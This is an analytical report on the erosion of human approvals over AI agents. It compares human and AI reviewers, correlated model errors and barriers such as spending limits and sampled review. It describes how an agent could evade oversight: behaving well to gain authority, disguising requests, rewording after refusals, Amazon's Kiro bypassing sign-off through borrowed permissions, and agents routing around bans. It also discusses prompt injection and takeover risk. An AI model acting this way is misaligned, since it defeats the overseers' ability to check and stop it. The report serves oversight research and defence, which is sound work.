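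The document describes good practice and imposes no requirements, so it is not evidence of what plants actually do. Existing safety law may be a stronger barrier for now. CISA warns that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires, and that auditors may struggle to trace an AI's decisions. Rules written to prevent explosions and floods may therefore keep some agents out of control rooms, at least until suppliers find a way to certify them.

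Suppliers are also building AI into the equipment itself, and some of these devices may need an internet connection. CISA expects more advanced ones that can change how equipment is controlled. A water company could therefore acquire an AI system by replacing an old controller, without anyone deciding that AI should run the pumps. Under the guidance, operators should use their contracts to demand details of such features and the ability to switch them off.

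CISA also warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. It recommends training them to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as separate temperature readings or what they can see and hear at the machine. Operators need these skills to approve changes as well as to handle emergencies. An operator who has never run the plant by hand can refuse an AI's suggestion, but may not be able to tell when to refuse it or what to do instead.

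## Which approvals go first, and why?

Human approval of individual actions has disappeared most in software development and least in laboratory ordering. The table ranks five areas by how often an action that used to wait for a person's approval now goes ahead without it. Nobody has measured all five on the same scale, so the order is a judgment, and the three middle places could easily change.

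| Rank | Area | Main evidence | What has mostly happened to the approval | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writing and releasing software | 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts off | It has gone, or an AI reviewer gives it | High |
| 2 | Purchases and expenses | Ramp's figures imply that software could settle 85–90% of expense transactions alone | People see only the exceptions | Medium for expenses, low for orders |
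| 3 | Payments | Coupa's agent prepares whole batches, but a person or a separate system must release them | It remains, but covers many payments at once | Low |
| 4 | Changes to infrastructure | Amazon's Kiro normally needs two people to sign off, though it once avoided this by using an engineer's broad permissions | It mostly remains for AI agents | Low |
| 5 | Laboratory orders | Suppliers' experts still examine the orders that software flags | Suppliers' staff see only the exceptions, but new rules add checks | Medium |

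The ranking leaves out automation that is much older than AI agents. Protective relays have long disconnected power lines without human approval, and the New York Fed was already handling most payments automatically in 2016. Counting these would move infrastructure and payments towards the top.

### Where businesses use agents

A survey by the consultancy McKinsey gives a partial check on this order. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, asked 1,719 people in May and June whether their organisations were scaling AI agents, meaning that they had moved beyond experiments and pilots. With the help of a summary in the trade publication IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, the results by business function are:

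| Business function | Organisations scaling agents there |
|---|---|
| IT, knowledge management, software engineering | 10–12% |
| Service operations, product or service development | 9% |
| Marketing and sales | 8% |
| Human resources | 7% |
| Risk, legal and compliance; strategy and corporate finance; supply chain and inventory | 5% |
| Manufacturing | 3% |

Software engineering is ahead of finance and supply chains, as in the ranking, but only by about two to one. The survey has no separate figure for laboratories, so it doesn't show whether they come last. It also counts agents that need permission for every step, so it shows where companies use agents but not what those agents may do without asking. McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, so it has an interest in the subject looking important.

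In the survey, 40% of organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue are scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share among smaller organisations has stayed at 22%. Agents are therefore spreading fastest in large companies, which also tend to have the most approval steps to remove.

The keenest adopters may still keep their approvals. Tinkoff and colleagues looked separately at 92 respondents whose organisations had gained the most from AI. These organisations were more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents in most functions, but they were also more likely to have decided when a person must check a model's output. The answers were self-reported, and an organisation can have a policy on human checks that nobody follows.

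### Gone, delegated, exceptional or nominal

An approval step can weaken in four ways, which leave different amounts of protection. A company may remove the step, as when a programmer turns off all permission prompts. The agent then acts without waiting for approval, and at best somebody reads the log afterwards.

A company may also give the approval step to an AI reviewer, as Anthropic has done by default for many customers. The action is still delayed, if only for a few seconds, and the reviewer can refuse it. But no named person has agreed to it, and nobody with outside knowledge of the project has looked at it.

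A third option is to have people review only the exceptions. Executives told PYMNTS that the size of a payment, unfamiliar activity and conflicting information help determine when an employee steps in. This makes good use of people's time, but they see only the requests that software flags. Suppose the software flags 30% of harmful requests and a person catches 60% of the flagged ones. Together they catch only 18% of harmful requests. The figure will be lower still if an AI can make its requests look ordinary.

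Sometimes the agent itself decides what counts as an exception. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped work on its own, 11% of the stops were to get approval or confirmation. This habit is useful in an honest agent, but a misaligned one could avoid asking about the actions that matter.

The last possibility is that the approval step remains but no longer works as a real check. This is the hardest to detect because the procedure and the signature stay the same. Some change advisory boards in the FCA's study rejected nothing all year and may be examples.

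Britain's data protection regulator has proposed a better test. Under the draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, human involvement is "meaningful" only if the person:

- reviews the decision while it can still change
- has the authority to change it
- understands how the system works and where it fails
- considers the relevant information

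The ICO's test requires a person to be meaningfully involved in every decision, so occasional spot checks or having designed the system don't count. The ICO wrote the test for decisions about individuals, but it would work for other approvals too. A finance manager who releases 171 payments after looking at the total would probably fail it. In an assessment of the guidance's likely impact, the ICO (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently.

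### What is an approval worth to a firm?

A firm that cares only about its own money should keep an approval step as long as

*q* × *p* × *L* > *C*

where *q* is the chance that a request is harmful, *p* is the chance that the approver catches it, *L* is what the firm would lose, and *C* is the cost of the review and the delay.

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and would cost the firm $10,000. Without any check, the firm loses an average of $1 per request. An approver who catches 13.6% of harmful requests saves about 14 cents of that. If the approver earns $60 an hour and takes two minutes per request, each review costs $2 before counting any delay, which is far more than it saves.

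Better approvers wouldn't change the answer, since even a perfect one would save only $1 per request. The step would pay for itself if the loss were more than about $147,000, or if at least one request in 680 were harmful.

The same calculation shows why AI reviewers are attractive. The catch rates below come from the experiments by Anthropic and Yan:

| Who checks the request | Catch rate | Value to the firm per request |
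|---|---|---|
| A person | 13.6% | 14 cents |
| A person who has already answered 50 or more prompts | 5% | 5 cents |
| A person in Yan's experiment | 60% | 60 cents |
| An AI reviewer | 89% | 89 cents |
| A person, after an AI reviewer has let the request through | 0.6% | 0.6 cents |

These rates may be quite wrong for invoices, but if they held, the firm would want an AI reviewer at any price below 89 cents per request. Once it had one, the human check would be worth less than a cent. The price matters to some firms, since about a fifth of respondents told Tinkoff and colleagues that operating costs had limited their use of AI.

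### From 20 requests a day to 2,000

An approver who gets 20 requests a day and spends two minutes on each spends 40 minutes a day on reviews. In most offices, the approver fits these in around other work, and nobody works out whether they are worthwhile. If agents raise the number of requests to 2,000, the reviews take 67 hours a day, and the firm needs eight or nine full-time approvers.

Reviewing each request has the same cost and benefit as before, but now somebody has to ask for the money. Over 250 working days, the firm would spend $1 million on reviews and catch about seven harmful requests, saving roughly $68,000. At the old volume, the approver would have caught one about every 15 years, so the step already cost more than it saved, but nobody had noticed.

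Fewer staff would make this worse, because each remaining approver would have more to read. In the survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, 39% of respondents expect AI to shrink their organisation's workforce in the coming year. They may be wrong, since 32% expected the same a year earlier and only 14% now say it happened.

The rule treats *q* as fixed, but separation of duties is partly meant to keep *q* low. A clerk who knows that a colleague will check the payment is less likely to try stealing, so thefts may rise after the firm removes the check. A firm would also estimate *q* from its records, which contain no requests from a misaligned AI, or none that anyone recognised. The estimate could be accurate for ordinary fraud but useless for an AI that behaves well for three years and then misbehaves.

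### Why software went first

Each term in the rule helps explain the ranking. Coding agents make far more requests than a laboratory does, and waiting for approval holds up their work more. An agent that could take its next step in a second may sit idle for ten minutes while the programmer gets coffee, whereas a biologist who is already going to wait several days for her DNA will hardly notice an hour's delay at the supplier.

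Reversibility affects the size of the loss. A programmer can usually undo a bad change to code, whereas a supplier can't recall a pathogen. In its study of agents' actions, Anthropic had Claude score groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how far the agent seemed to act without explicit instructions:

| Action | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
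| Putting bug fixes on live websites | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |

These examples suggest that people supervise agents more closely where mistakes are more dangerous. But Anthropic chose them because they were extreme, and it couldn't tell which actions were simulations. Reversibility alone also doesn't easily explain the cryptocurrency trades, because a completed trade is generally hard to undo. The need for speed may explain them better, since prices can move while an agent waits for permission.

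Software can also check code and invoices more easily than it can check a customer's reasons for ordering DNA. Where automated checks work well, a firm loses less protection by removing the human approver, at least against the mistakes those checks can detect.

Finally, approvals disappear as people come to trust the system. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks Anthropic staff gave it doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The payments executives interviewed by PYMNTS likewise want evidence that a system can handle a decision before they delegate it. A good record is reasonable evidence of competence but much weaker evidence of good intentions, since a misaligned AI could behave well while it waits for more authority.

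### The harm a firm leaves out

In the rule, *L* is the firm's own loss. Suppose the harmful request would cost the firm $10,000 but would also do $1 million of damage to other people. The approver then saves society nearly $14 per request for the same $2, so the step is well worth keeping. But the firm itself still saves only 14 cents per request, so it removes the step, even if nobody there is careless or greedy.

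In practice, a company's failures can harm people outside it. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed millions of computers that belonged to other organisations. Some DNA suppliers told testers that they didn't ask for proof of authorisation because asking would lose them customers. If a pathogen were released, most of the victims would be people who had never dealt with the supplier.

Liability is the usual remedy. If courts make firms pay for the damage they do to others, that damage becomes part of *L*. According to PYMNTS, companies remain answerable for the outcome after they remove a manual approval, which should make them more cautious. But liability works best for harms that are moderately large and easy to trace. A company can't pay out more than it owns, victims may be unable to show which of a thousand automated purchases contributed to a disaster, and after an AI takeover there might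 be no court to sue in.

Society can't decide how many approvals to keep by multiplying the possible loss by its probability. If the loss is the permanent end of human control, even a one-in-a-trillion chance can justify almost any amount of paperwork, and nobody knows the true chance that a given invoice is part of a takeover. The calculation is therefore not a reason to keep every approval, but it does show that a firm's decision to drop one is weak evidence of whether the step was useful to anybody else.

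### Which laws keep a person involved?

The law can require a firm to keep an approval it would rather drop. The best-known rule on human oversight of AI, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring, and AI that performs a safety function in some regulated products. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to understand its limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias.

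None of this requires anyone to approve each action. An operator who watches a screen and has a stop button could satisfy much of Article 14. The only approval step is for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, where two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where the law considers it disproportionate.

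Article 14 isn't in force yet either. Standards and national authorities weren't ready, so *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for listed sensitive uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private company could install a high-risk system in November 2027 and keep using it without meeting Article 14.

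Most of the agents in the ranking probably fall outside Article 14, because writing code for a shop or paying invoices isn't normally a high-risk use. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the draft guidelines for infrastructure as a "narrow gateway", because a system has to meet several conditions at once. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* classes AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not AI that optimises a data network. It also excludes AI that forecasts imbalances in the electricity grid, even though the Commission accepts that a bad forecast could affect the grid's stability.

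Financial control rules cover more of the approvals in purchasing and payments, but they are flexible about who or what gives them. The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year, and the chief executive and finance chief to personally certify the company's reports. The Act doesn't require a person to approve each payment, so a company can replace a clerk with software if it can satisfy its managers and auditors that the new control works. Having to satisfy auditors probably slows automation without preventing it, since they have long experience of testing signatures and much less of testing AI agents.

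Data protection law comes closest to requiring a person's judgment in individual cases. In Britain, the rules on automated decisions apply when a decision is about a person, has legal or similarly serious effects, and is made without meaningful human involvement. They can cover a refused loan or a frozen bank account, but not an order for laptops.

These rules became weaker in Britain on 5 February 2026. The law used to ban such decisions with exceptions and now allows them with safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

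The EU may or may not follow. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that a European Commission proposal would move away from the current approach of prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among member states later dropped that change. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October. The European Parliament still had to settle its own position before negotiations could begin, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

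Privacy law is relevant to the risk of an AI takeover. The ICO's examples of decisions with legal effects include visas, tax bills, fines and access to public services, and an AI trying to control people, not only money or machines, would need power over decisions like these. Many of them now go through civil servants. Lawmakers who make such decisions easier to automate are thinking about efficiency and fairness to individuals, and have little reason to consider what else the civil servants might be preventing.

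## What is lost with the approver, and can anything replace it?

Suppose an AI reviewer takes over a clerk's job of approving supplier payments. The company keeps some of what the clerk provided, and the AI is probably more attentive.

The most visible change is the shorter delay. The AI reviewer answers within seconds, so new information has no time to arrive. The clerk's slowness also limited the number of payments. Without that limit, an agent that finds a kind of request the AI reviewer accepts could repeat it thousands of times. A timer and a daily limit would easily fix both problems, but the company has to think to add them.

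An AI reviewer can improve attention because it reads the thousandth request as carefully as the first. Anthropic gives examples from its own offices. In one, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In another, a user wanted read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The AI reviewer blocked both actions. A busy engineer might have approved either, since both look like ordinary steps towards finishing a task.

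A company can give an automated reviewer only the context that somebody has written down. Anthropic improved its AI reviewer by telling it more about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public or private. A company could likewise tell a payments reviewer which suppliers are new, but it couldn't pass on what an experienced clerk knows about a customer's habits and has never had a reason to record.

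An AI reviewer gives a separate judgment only if it doesn't share the flaws of the agent it reviews, and this independence can matter more than the reviewer's catch rate.

### The witness who could refuse or tell someone

An AI reviewer can refuse a request, and a boss can't intimidate it. Anthropic designed its reviewer never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets outside. But a user can still switch to another mode or run the command personally, and administrators can change many of the rules, so the refusal holds only if the people who control the settings let it. A manager who wants to get past a human clerk's refusal has to argue with the clerk, overrule them or move them to another job, and colleagues may notice.

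A clerk who approves a strange payment may also remember it and later mention it to an auditor, a regulator or a friend. Suppose 20 clerks each approve one part of a plan, and each has an independent 5% chance of later telling somebody who follows it up. The chance that at least one does is 64%. An AI reviewer's log goes to whoever runs the system. If that is the person planning a coup, or the misaligned AI itself, perhaps nobody else will read it.

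Refusals by software also tend to have milder consequences than refusals by people. When OpenAI's AI reviewer refuses a request, it gives the agent its reasons, and in more than half of cases the agent finds an acceptable way to continue, according to Trębacz and colleagues. This helps an honest agent, but a misaligned agent can use the reasons to reword its request and try again. OpenAI limits this problem by stopping the agent after repeated refusals and monitoring for attempts to game the reviewer. But a misaligned agent's plan is still far more likely to succeed when a refusal doesn't lead to an inquiry.

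Companies can keep a named person answerable without asking that person to approve anything. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* describes how Amazon does this. Each agent has its own identity, so the log shows that an agent acted on a person's behalf, not that the person acted. If the agent causes an outage, the person who deployed it is responsible. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre likewise advises organisations to name the people responsible for their agents and keep records of what the agents do, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026).

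This gives Eric a reason to set the agent up carefully, and it gives investigators somewhere to start. But Eric never saw the action, so he can't say whether anything about it looked odd at the time. The arrangement also doesn't deter the agent. Separation of duties has always relied partly on fear of punishment, and Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, points out that people fear losing their jobs or going to jail but agents don't.

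### Could people take the work back?

A company that regrets automating its approvals can switch the prompts back on in an afternoon, but it may no longer have anyone who can answer them well. In the experiments on approvers, experienced programmers and radiologists did much better than beginners. People learn this kind of skill mostly by doing the work, so automating the work takes away the practice. CISA's warning about control-room staff who can no longer run a plant by hand also applies to an accounts office.

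The loss may take years to show, because staff who learned the job before the change still know what a normal payment looks like. Problems would come after they retire, since their successors have only ever watched the software. If the company then wanted to bring back human approval, it would need far more approvers than it used to employ, because agents make so many more requests. It would probably be looking for them just after something had gone badly wrong.

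The Understanding AI essay *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* argues that as agents take over routine coding, programmers can spend more time on reviews, and releases could become more rigorous. So far this has not happened at the company that He and colleagues studied, where the typical reviewer commented on no more changes than before.

Loss of skill affects how easily people could reverse a loss of control. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that handing authority to AI isn't in itself permanent disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, replacements for the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The danger is that none of these will offer a realistic way back. A legal right to overrule an AI is of little use to an office where nobody has the skill to tell when the AI is wrong.

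### The case for AI reviewers

Supporters of AI reviewers can point to more than Anthropic's experiment and its flagged sessions, where serious unrequested harm was less than half as common with an AI reviewer (2.4% against 6.3%). OpenAI tested its own reviewer on artificial cases, and Trębacz and colleagues report these results:

| Test | What the AI reviewer had to stop | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
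| Overeagerness | An agent going too far to finish its task, for example by weakening security settings | 90.3% |
| Prompt injection | Instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads, so that it runs hostile code, reveals secrets or uploads data | 99.3% |
| MonitoringBench (Hard) | At least one action in a longer series | 96.1% |

The prompt-injection figure falls to 90.2% if it includes attempts to delete or tamper with data. Trębacz and colleagues say the AI reviewer mostly let those through because it rated them as not serious enough, and the researchers often agreed.

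Outside testers have found weaknesses that companies could then fix. Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened its automated reviewer against the attacks that Apollo shared, and Apollo tested it again with others it had withheld. The reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Software has an advantage over human approvers here, because a company can test it on thousands of fake attacks and correct it overnight, while retraining a department takes months.

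Anthropic also paid another firm, Trajectory Labs, to try 720 prompt injections on each of several models. None succeeded against the Claude models with the AI reviewer on, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so this result shows little about how much the reviewer helps. The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's AI reviewer, a reduction of more than two-thirds. However, Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, paid for the test, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer soon afterwards.

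Trębacz and colleagues add that manual approval can make people less safe, because users who tire of interruptions find ways to turn it off. An imperfect AI reviewer that people leave on would prevent more harm than a careful human approval step that they switch off. Separation of duties also supports using an AI reviewer. Developers train the main agent to finish its task, which gives it an incentive to treat an approval as an obstacle, while the reviewer only decides whether an action should run.

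All this is good evidence that AI reviewers stop accidents and outside attackers. The evidence on misaligned AI is much weaker. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI warn that people should not treat their reviewer as protection against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intentions. Such a model might write a request that looks harmless, or work inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never sees what it does. The researchers recommend additional checks, such as monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI had no commercial reason to volunteer this limitation, which makes the warning easier to believe than the detection rates.

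### When the reviewer has the agent's flaw

In Anthropic's experiment, the AI reviewer missed 11% of dangerous commands. If its chance of catching each command were independent, a plan that needed five approvals would get past it about once in 60,000 attempts, compared with almost half the time for five human approvers. These odds depend on the AI reviewer's mistakes being unrelated to the agent's.

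Suppose instead that the two might share a flaw. They could be copies of one model that learned the same unintended goal, or the reviewer might be blind to the same trick that the agent has learned to use. Let *q* now stand for the chance that the AI reviewer has the agent's flaw. If it does, it approves every step. If it doesn't, it catches each step 89% of the time. A plan that needs *k* approvals then passes with probability

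*q* + (1 − *q*)(0.11)^*k*

For plans with many steps, the second term becomes tiny and the result is almost exactly *q*. More approvals from the same AI reviewer can't reduce the risk below *q*.

| Approvals needed | Human approvers (13.6% each) | AI reviewer, *q* = 0 | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.25 | *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 11% | 20% | 33% | 56% |
| 5 | 48% | under 0.01% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
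| 10 | 23% | under 0.01% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | under 0.01% | 10% | 25% | 50% |

Human approvers do better than the AI reviewer only when *q* is above 0.85 for a single approval, about 0.48 for a five-step plan, or about 0.23 for a ten-step plan. The threshold falls as plans get longer because each new approver adds another chance, however small, to notice something.

This assumes that human approvers judge independently, which makes them look more effective than they are. In the earlier example, where every approver missed the same half of all bad plans, ten people let 52% of bad plans through, and five would let through 60%. An AI reviewer would do better than either group if *q* were below that group's figure.

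The formula overstates the reliability of AI reviewers too, because it assumes that a reviewer without the shared flaw has an independent 89% chance of catching each step. A request that fools a model once may well fool it again. If the reviewer either caught a plan at the first step or missed all of it, the crossover points would fall to 0.42 for five steps and 0.14 for ten. The comparison also assumes that one catch ends the plan, and both catch rates come from a single experiment with obviously dangerous commands.

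### How alike are AI systems' mistakes?

Nobody can measure *q* for an undiscovered flaw, but researchers have measured how often AI systems make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges which of two responses was better and compared their answers with trusted ones. On one set of 400 pairs, three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

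The average correlation between their errors, *ρ*, was 0.56. At that level, when one of the judges is wrong, another is wrong about 60% of the time, compared with about 8% if their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

For three judges, this gives 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4. A company using three AI reviewers might therefore get only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent reviewers would provide.

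Using a reviewer from another company may not help much. In the same study, judges from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models from Google did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) is more encouraging on this point, because it found that models from the same developer, or with the same base architecture, had substantially more similar errors. Both studies found that accurate models tend to share more of their errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more similar as models became more capable, and warns that people may rely more on AI oversight just as its failures become more alike.

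A different kind of software may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another type of AI judge, and found that their errors were correlated too. It tested only two decision models and acknowledges that this is too few to represent the class.

Weaker models seem to offer more independence. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of smaller, freely available ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of that mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. A company may have to accept less accuracy on ordinary mistakes to reduce the risk that all its reviewers fail together.

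These studies mostly test judgments about answers, not about whether to let an agent act, and a shared mistake is different from a shared goal. If the 60% figure carried over to *q*, human approvers would do better on both five-step and ten-step plans, but no experiment shows that it does. The studies do give reason to doubt that *q* is close to zero, particularly when one company supplies both the agent and the reviewer, as OpenAI does by using a separate Codex agent as its reviewer.

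People may be most useful as a second check behind an AI reviewer. With a ten-step plan and a *q* of 0.25, a quarter of plans get past the software. If ten people also had to approve, each with an independent 13.6% chance of catching the plan, only about 6% would get through. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught just six of the 116 commands that the AI reviewer missed. At that rate, about 15% of plans would get through. This lower rate may be too pessimistic here, since a request that passes only because the reviewer shares the agent's goal might not look harmless to a person.

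### Deliberate barriers, and what they cost

An organisation can build deliberate barriers where they do the most good, instead of asking people to approve everything. The table gives illustrative costs for an office where agents make 2,000 requests a day and staff earn $60 an hour. Having a person spend two minutes reviewing each request would cost $4,000 a day.

| Barrier | How the office uses it | What it restores | Staff cost per day |
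|---|---|---|---|
| Hard spending limit | Program code blocks anything above a daily total | The cap on volume | Almost nothing |
| Waiting period | The 100 largest payments wait for 24 hours | Delay | Almost nothing, but 100 payments go out late |
| Call through a second channel | Staff phone the supplier about 20 new or changed bank accounts, at 10 minutes each | Context and a separate source | $200 |
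| Two-person key | Two people spend 10 minutes each on the five most dangerous actions | Separate judgment and witnesses | $100 |
| Approval of plans | A person spends 10 minutes on each of 40 plans, which cover all 2,000 actions | Attention and the power to refuse | $400 |
| Sampled review | People check a random 5% of requests, some of them planted fakes | Attention and practice | $200 |

Hard limits work on a persuasive agent because ordinary program code enforces them and can't be persuaded. Amazon combines fixed bans on destructive actions, a maximum set of permissions for each agent, and narrower permissions for each task. Brandwine admits that none of this is foolproof. An agent that isn't allowed to delete a database often tries to get the same result another way. He reports "dramatically better results" from also telling the agent why the action would do harm. That should help with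 an honest agent pursuing a bad idea, but there is no reason to expect it to stop one whose goal is the harmful result.

Understanding AI argues that access limits suit agents even better than they suit people. An employee does many jobs in a week and needs access to many files, while a company can make a new copy of an agent for each task and give it only the access that task requires. A reader objected that this works only until an AI can hack its way out. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, by agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated, suggests the reader was right to worry, but the limits are still worth having against less capable AI.

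The best evidence for a waiting period is the Bangladesh Bank theft, where the 30 orders on hold stayed unpaid while people in two countries tried to reach each other. But a wait achieves nothing if nobody hears about the request in the meantime, and a patient AI can wait until it ends. Delay also has a drawback that the table doesn't show, which is the large, risky batches of changes that DORA blamed on slow approvals. Waiting periods therefore suit actions where the next stage is slow anyway. Understanding AI points out that a factory takes months or years to build, so even a month spent reviewing its design makes little difference to when it opens.

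Phoning the supposed sender of a request can reveal that they know nothing about it. The caller has to use a number the organisation already held, because an agent could put its own number on the invoice. AI can also imitate voices, so an incoming call is much weaker evidence than an outgoing one. Somebody also has to be there to answer, as the Bangladesh Bank theft shows. The evidence comes more from cases than from experiments.

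The evidence for two-person checks is better but mixed. A second nurse helped in a simulation, but on real wards second nurses hardly ever checked independently. An organisation that uses two people should therefore keep the first person's opinion from the second. It also has to close any route around the approvals, like the one that let Amazon's Kiro avoid both of its own. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, now says that an agent should at most inherit the permissions of the employee it works for, and that many jobs call for less, according to Observer. After the Kiro outage, giving an agent fewer permissions than the employee looks more important than capping them at the employee's level.

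Approving plans is attractive because people seem to treat it as a real decision. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands. Understanding AI observes that organisations already handle important choices this way, with someone writing a proposal and others criticising it before anyone acts. In its example, a chief executive sees a factory blueprint and realises that she forgot to mention one of her aims, which an AI could not have known, however intelligent it was. But an agent may depart from the plan after approval. Software can check whether each action fits the plan, but this brings back the problem of a reviewer that may share the agent's flaw.

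Sampled review gives each bad request only a small chance of being discovered. If people check 5% of requests and catch 60% of the bad ones they see, a plan with ten bad requests has a 26% chance of being discovered. If they catch only 13.6%, the chance falls to about 7%. The office would have to hold the sampled requests until somebody had checked them, because a later check would be only an audit and couldn't stop a bad request. The agent mustn't be able to tell which requests the office will sample.

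Planted fakes make sampling more valuable than those percentages suggest. They make bad requests less rare and let the organisation measure its actual catch rate, which few offices know. Reviewing regular samples would also keep staff in practice, in case the company ever needs to take the work back. The same fakes can test AI reviewers. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find mistakes that several judges share. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at Forrester, told Observer that customers need independent ways to test controls when one provider supplies both the agents and the software that restrains them.

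The office could operate all six barriers for about $900 a day, less than a quarter of the cost of reviewing everything. In the earlier example, one request in 10,000 was harmful and cost the firm $10,000. At that rate, harmful requests would cost this office about $2,000 a day without any checks, and an AI reviewer that caught 89% of them would reduce the loss to $220 a day. The office would then be spending $900 to prevent part of a $220 loss, so it would probably buy only the cheapest barriers unless a regulator, an insurer or a large customer insisted on more.

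### Remove the friction or keep it?

Some people in the industry think asking a person to approve each action does more harm than good. Brandwine told The Register in June 2026 that having a person approve an agent's actions "isn't necessarily the gold standard". He compares approvers with nurses in an emergency room, who respond to every alarm on their first day but become less disciplined after weeks of false ones. He says people asked to approve one action after another will do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". The experimental evidence supports this, at least for frequent prompts about routine commands.

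The Next Web reports that IBM wants people to be accountable at every stage of AI development and has warned that putting a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering". The phrase presumably means that an approver takes the blame for a decision they had no real chance to check, a problem Citibank's staff may also have faced.

Amazon's own practice is less settled than Brandwine's argument. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that an internal briefing attributed recent outages partly to new uses of AI for which good safeguards did not yet exist. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* interprets the extra reviews that followed as putting people back in the loop, though Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for AI-assisted work. By December, Amazon described its approach as keeping people "on the loop", which,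 according to Mint's *Amazon offers trustworthy AI agents with humans in charge*, means that managers decide in advance what an agent may do and which data it may use. Amazon also sells agents, and customers get more work out of agents that don't stop for approval.

The case for keeping friction comes from a different field, the regulation of online services. Frischmann and Benesch (2023), in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, argue that the push to make these services effortless has hidden social harms, including weakening people's ability to think and decide for themselves. They want regulators to be able to require some friction, such as a delay before a social media post appears, a notice that encourages people to deliberate, or a question that tests whether a user understands the consequences of a click. Most of the article is about whether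 such rules would survive a free-speech challenge under the US Constitution. It doesn't discuss approvals for AI agents, so it supports keeping those approvals only by analogy.

Friction can also fail. WhatsApp added friction to fight false news, and policymakers praised it as a model. *Fact and Friction*, a study by legal and technical scholars, confirmed many of the company's claims about how the restrictions work but found many ways around them. If ordinary users can evade a restriction, a capable agent probably can too.

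The two sides' positions are closer than their slogans. Frischmann and Benesch value friction only as a means to an end, and they criticise interfaces that train people to click "I agree" automatically. A permission prompt that users accept 97% of the time may be training them in the same way, so neither side has much reason to defend it. They differ over the remedy. Brandwine would rely on permissions and accountability, while Frischmann and Benesch's approach would be to redesign the prompt so that people have to think.

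For routine commands in a sandbox, Brandwine's argument is stronger, because a person adds little and gets worse with practice. For rare actions that are hard to undo, a redesigned approval could be worth the trouble. Citibank's software showed a warning with no amount, but it could have made each of the three approvers type in the sum they expected to send. They would have entered about $7.8 million, and the software could have refused to release the other $894 million.
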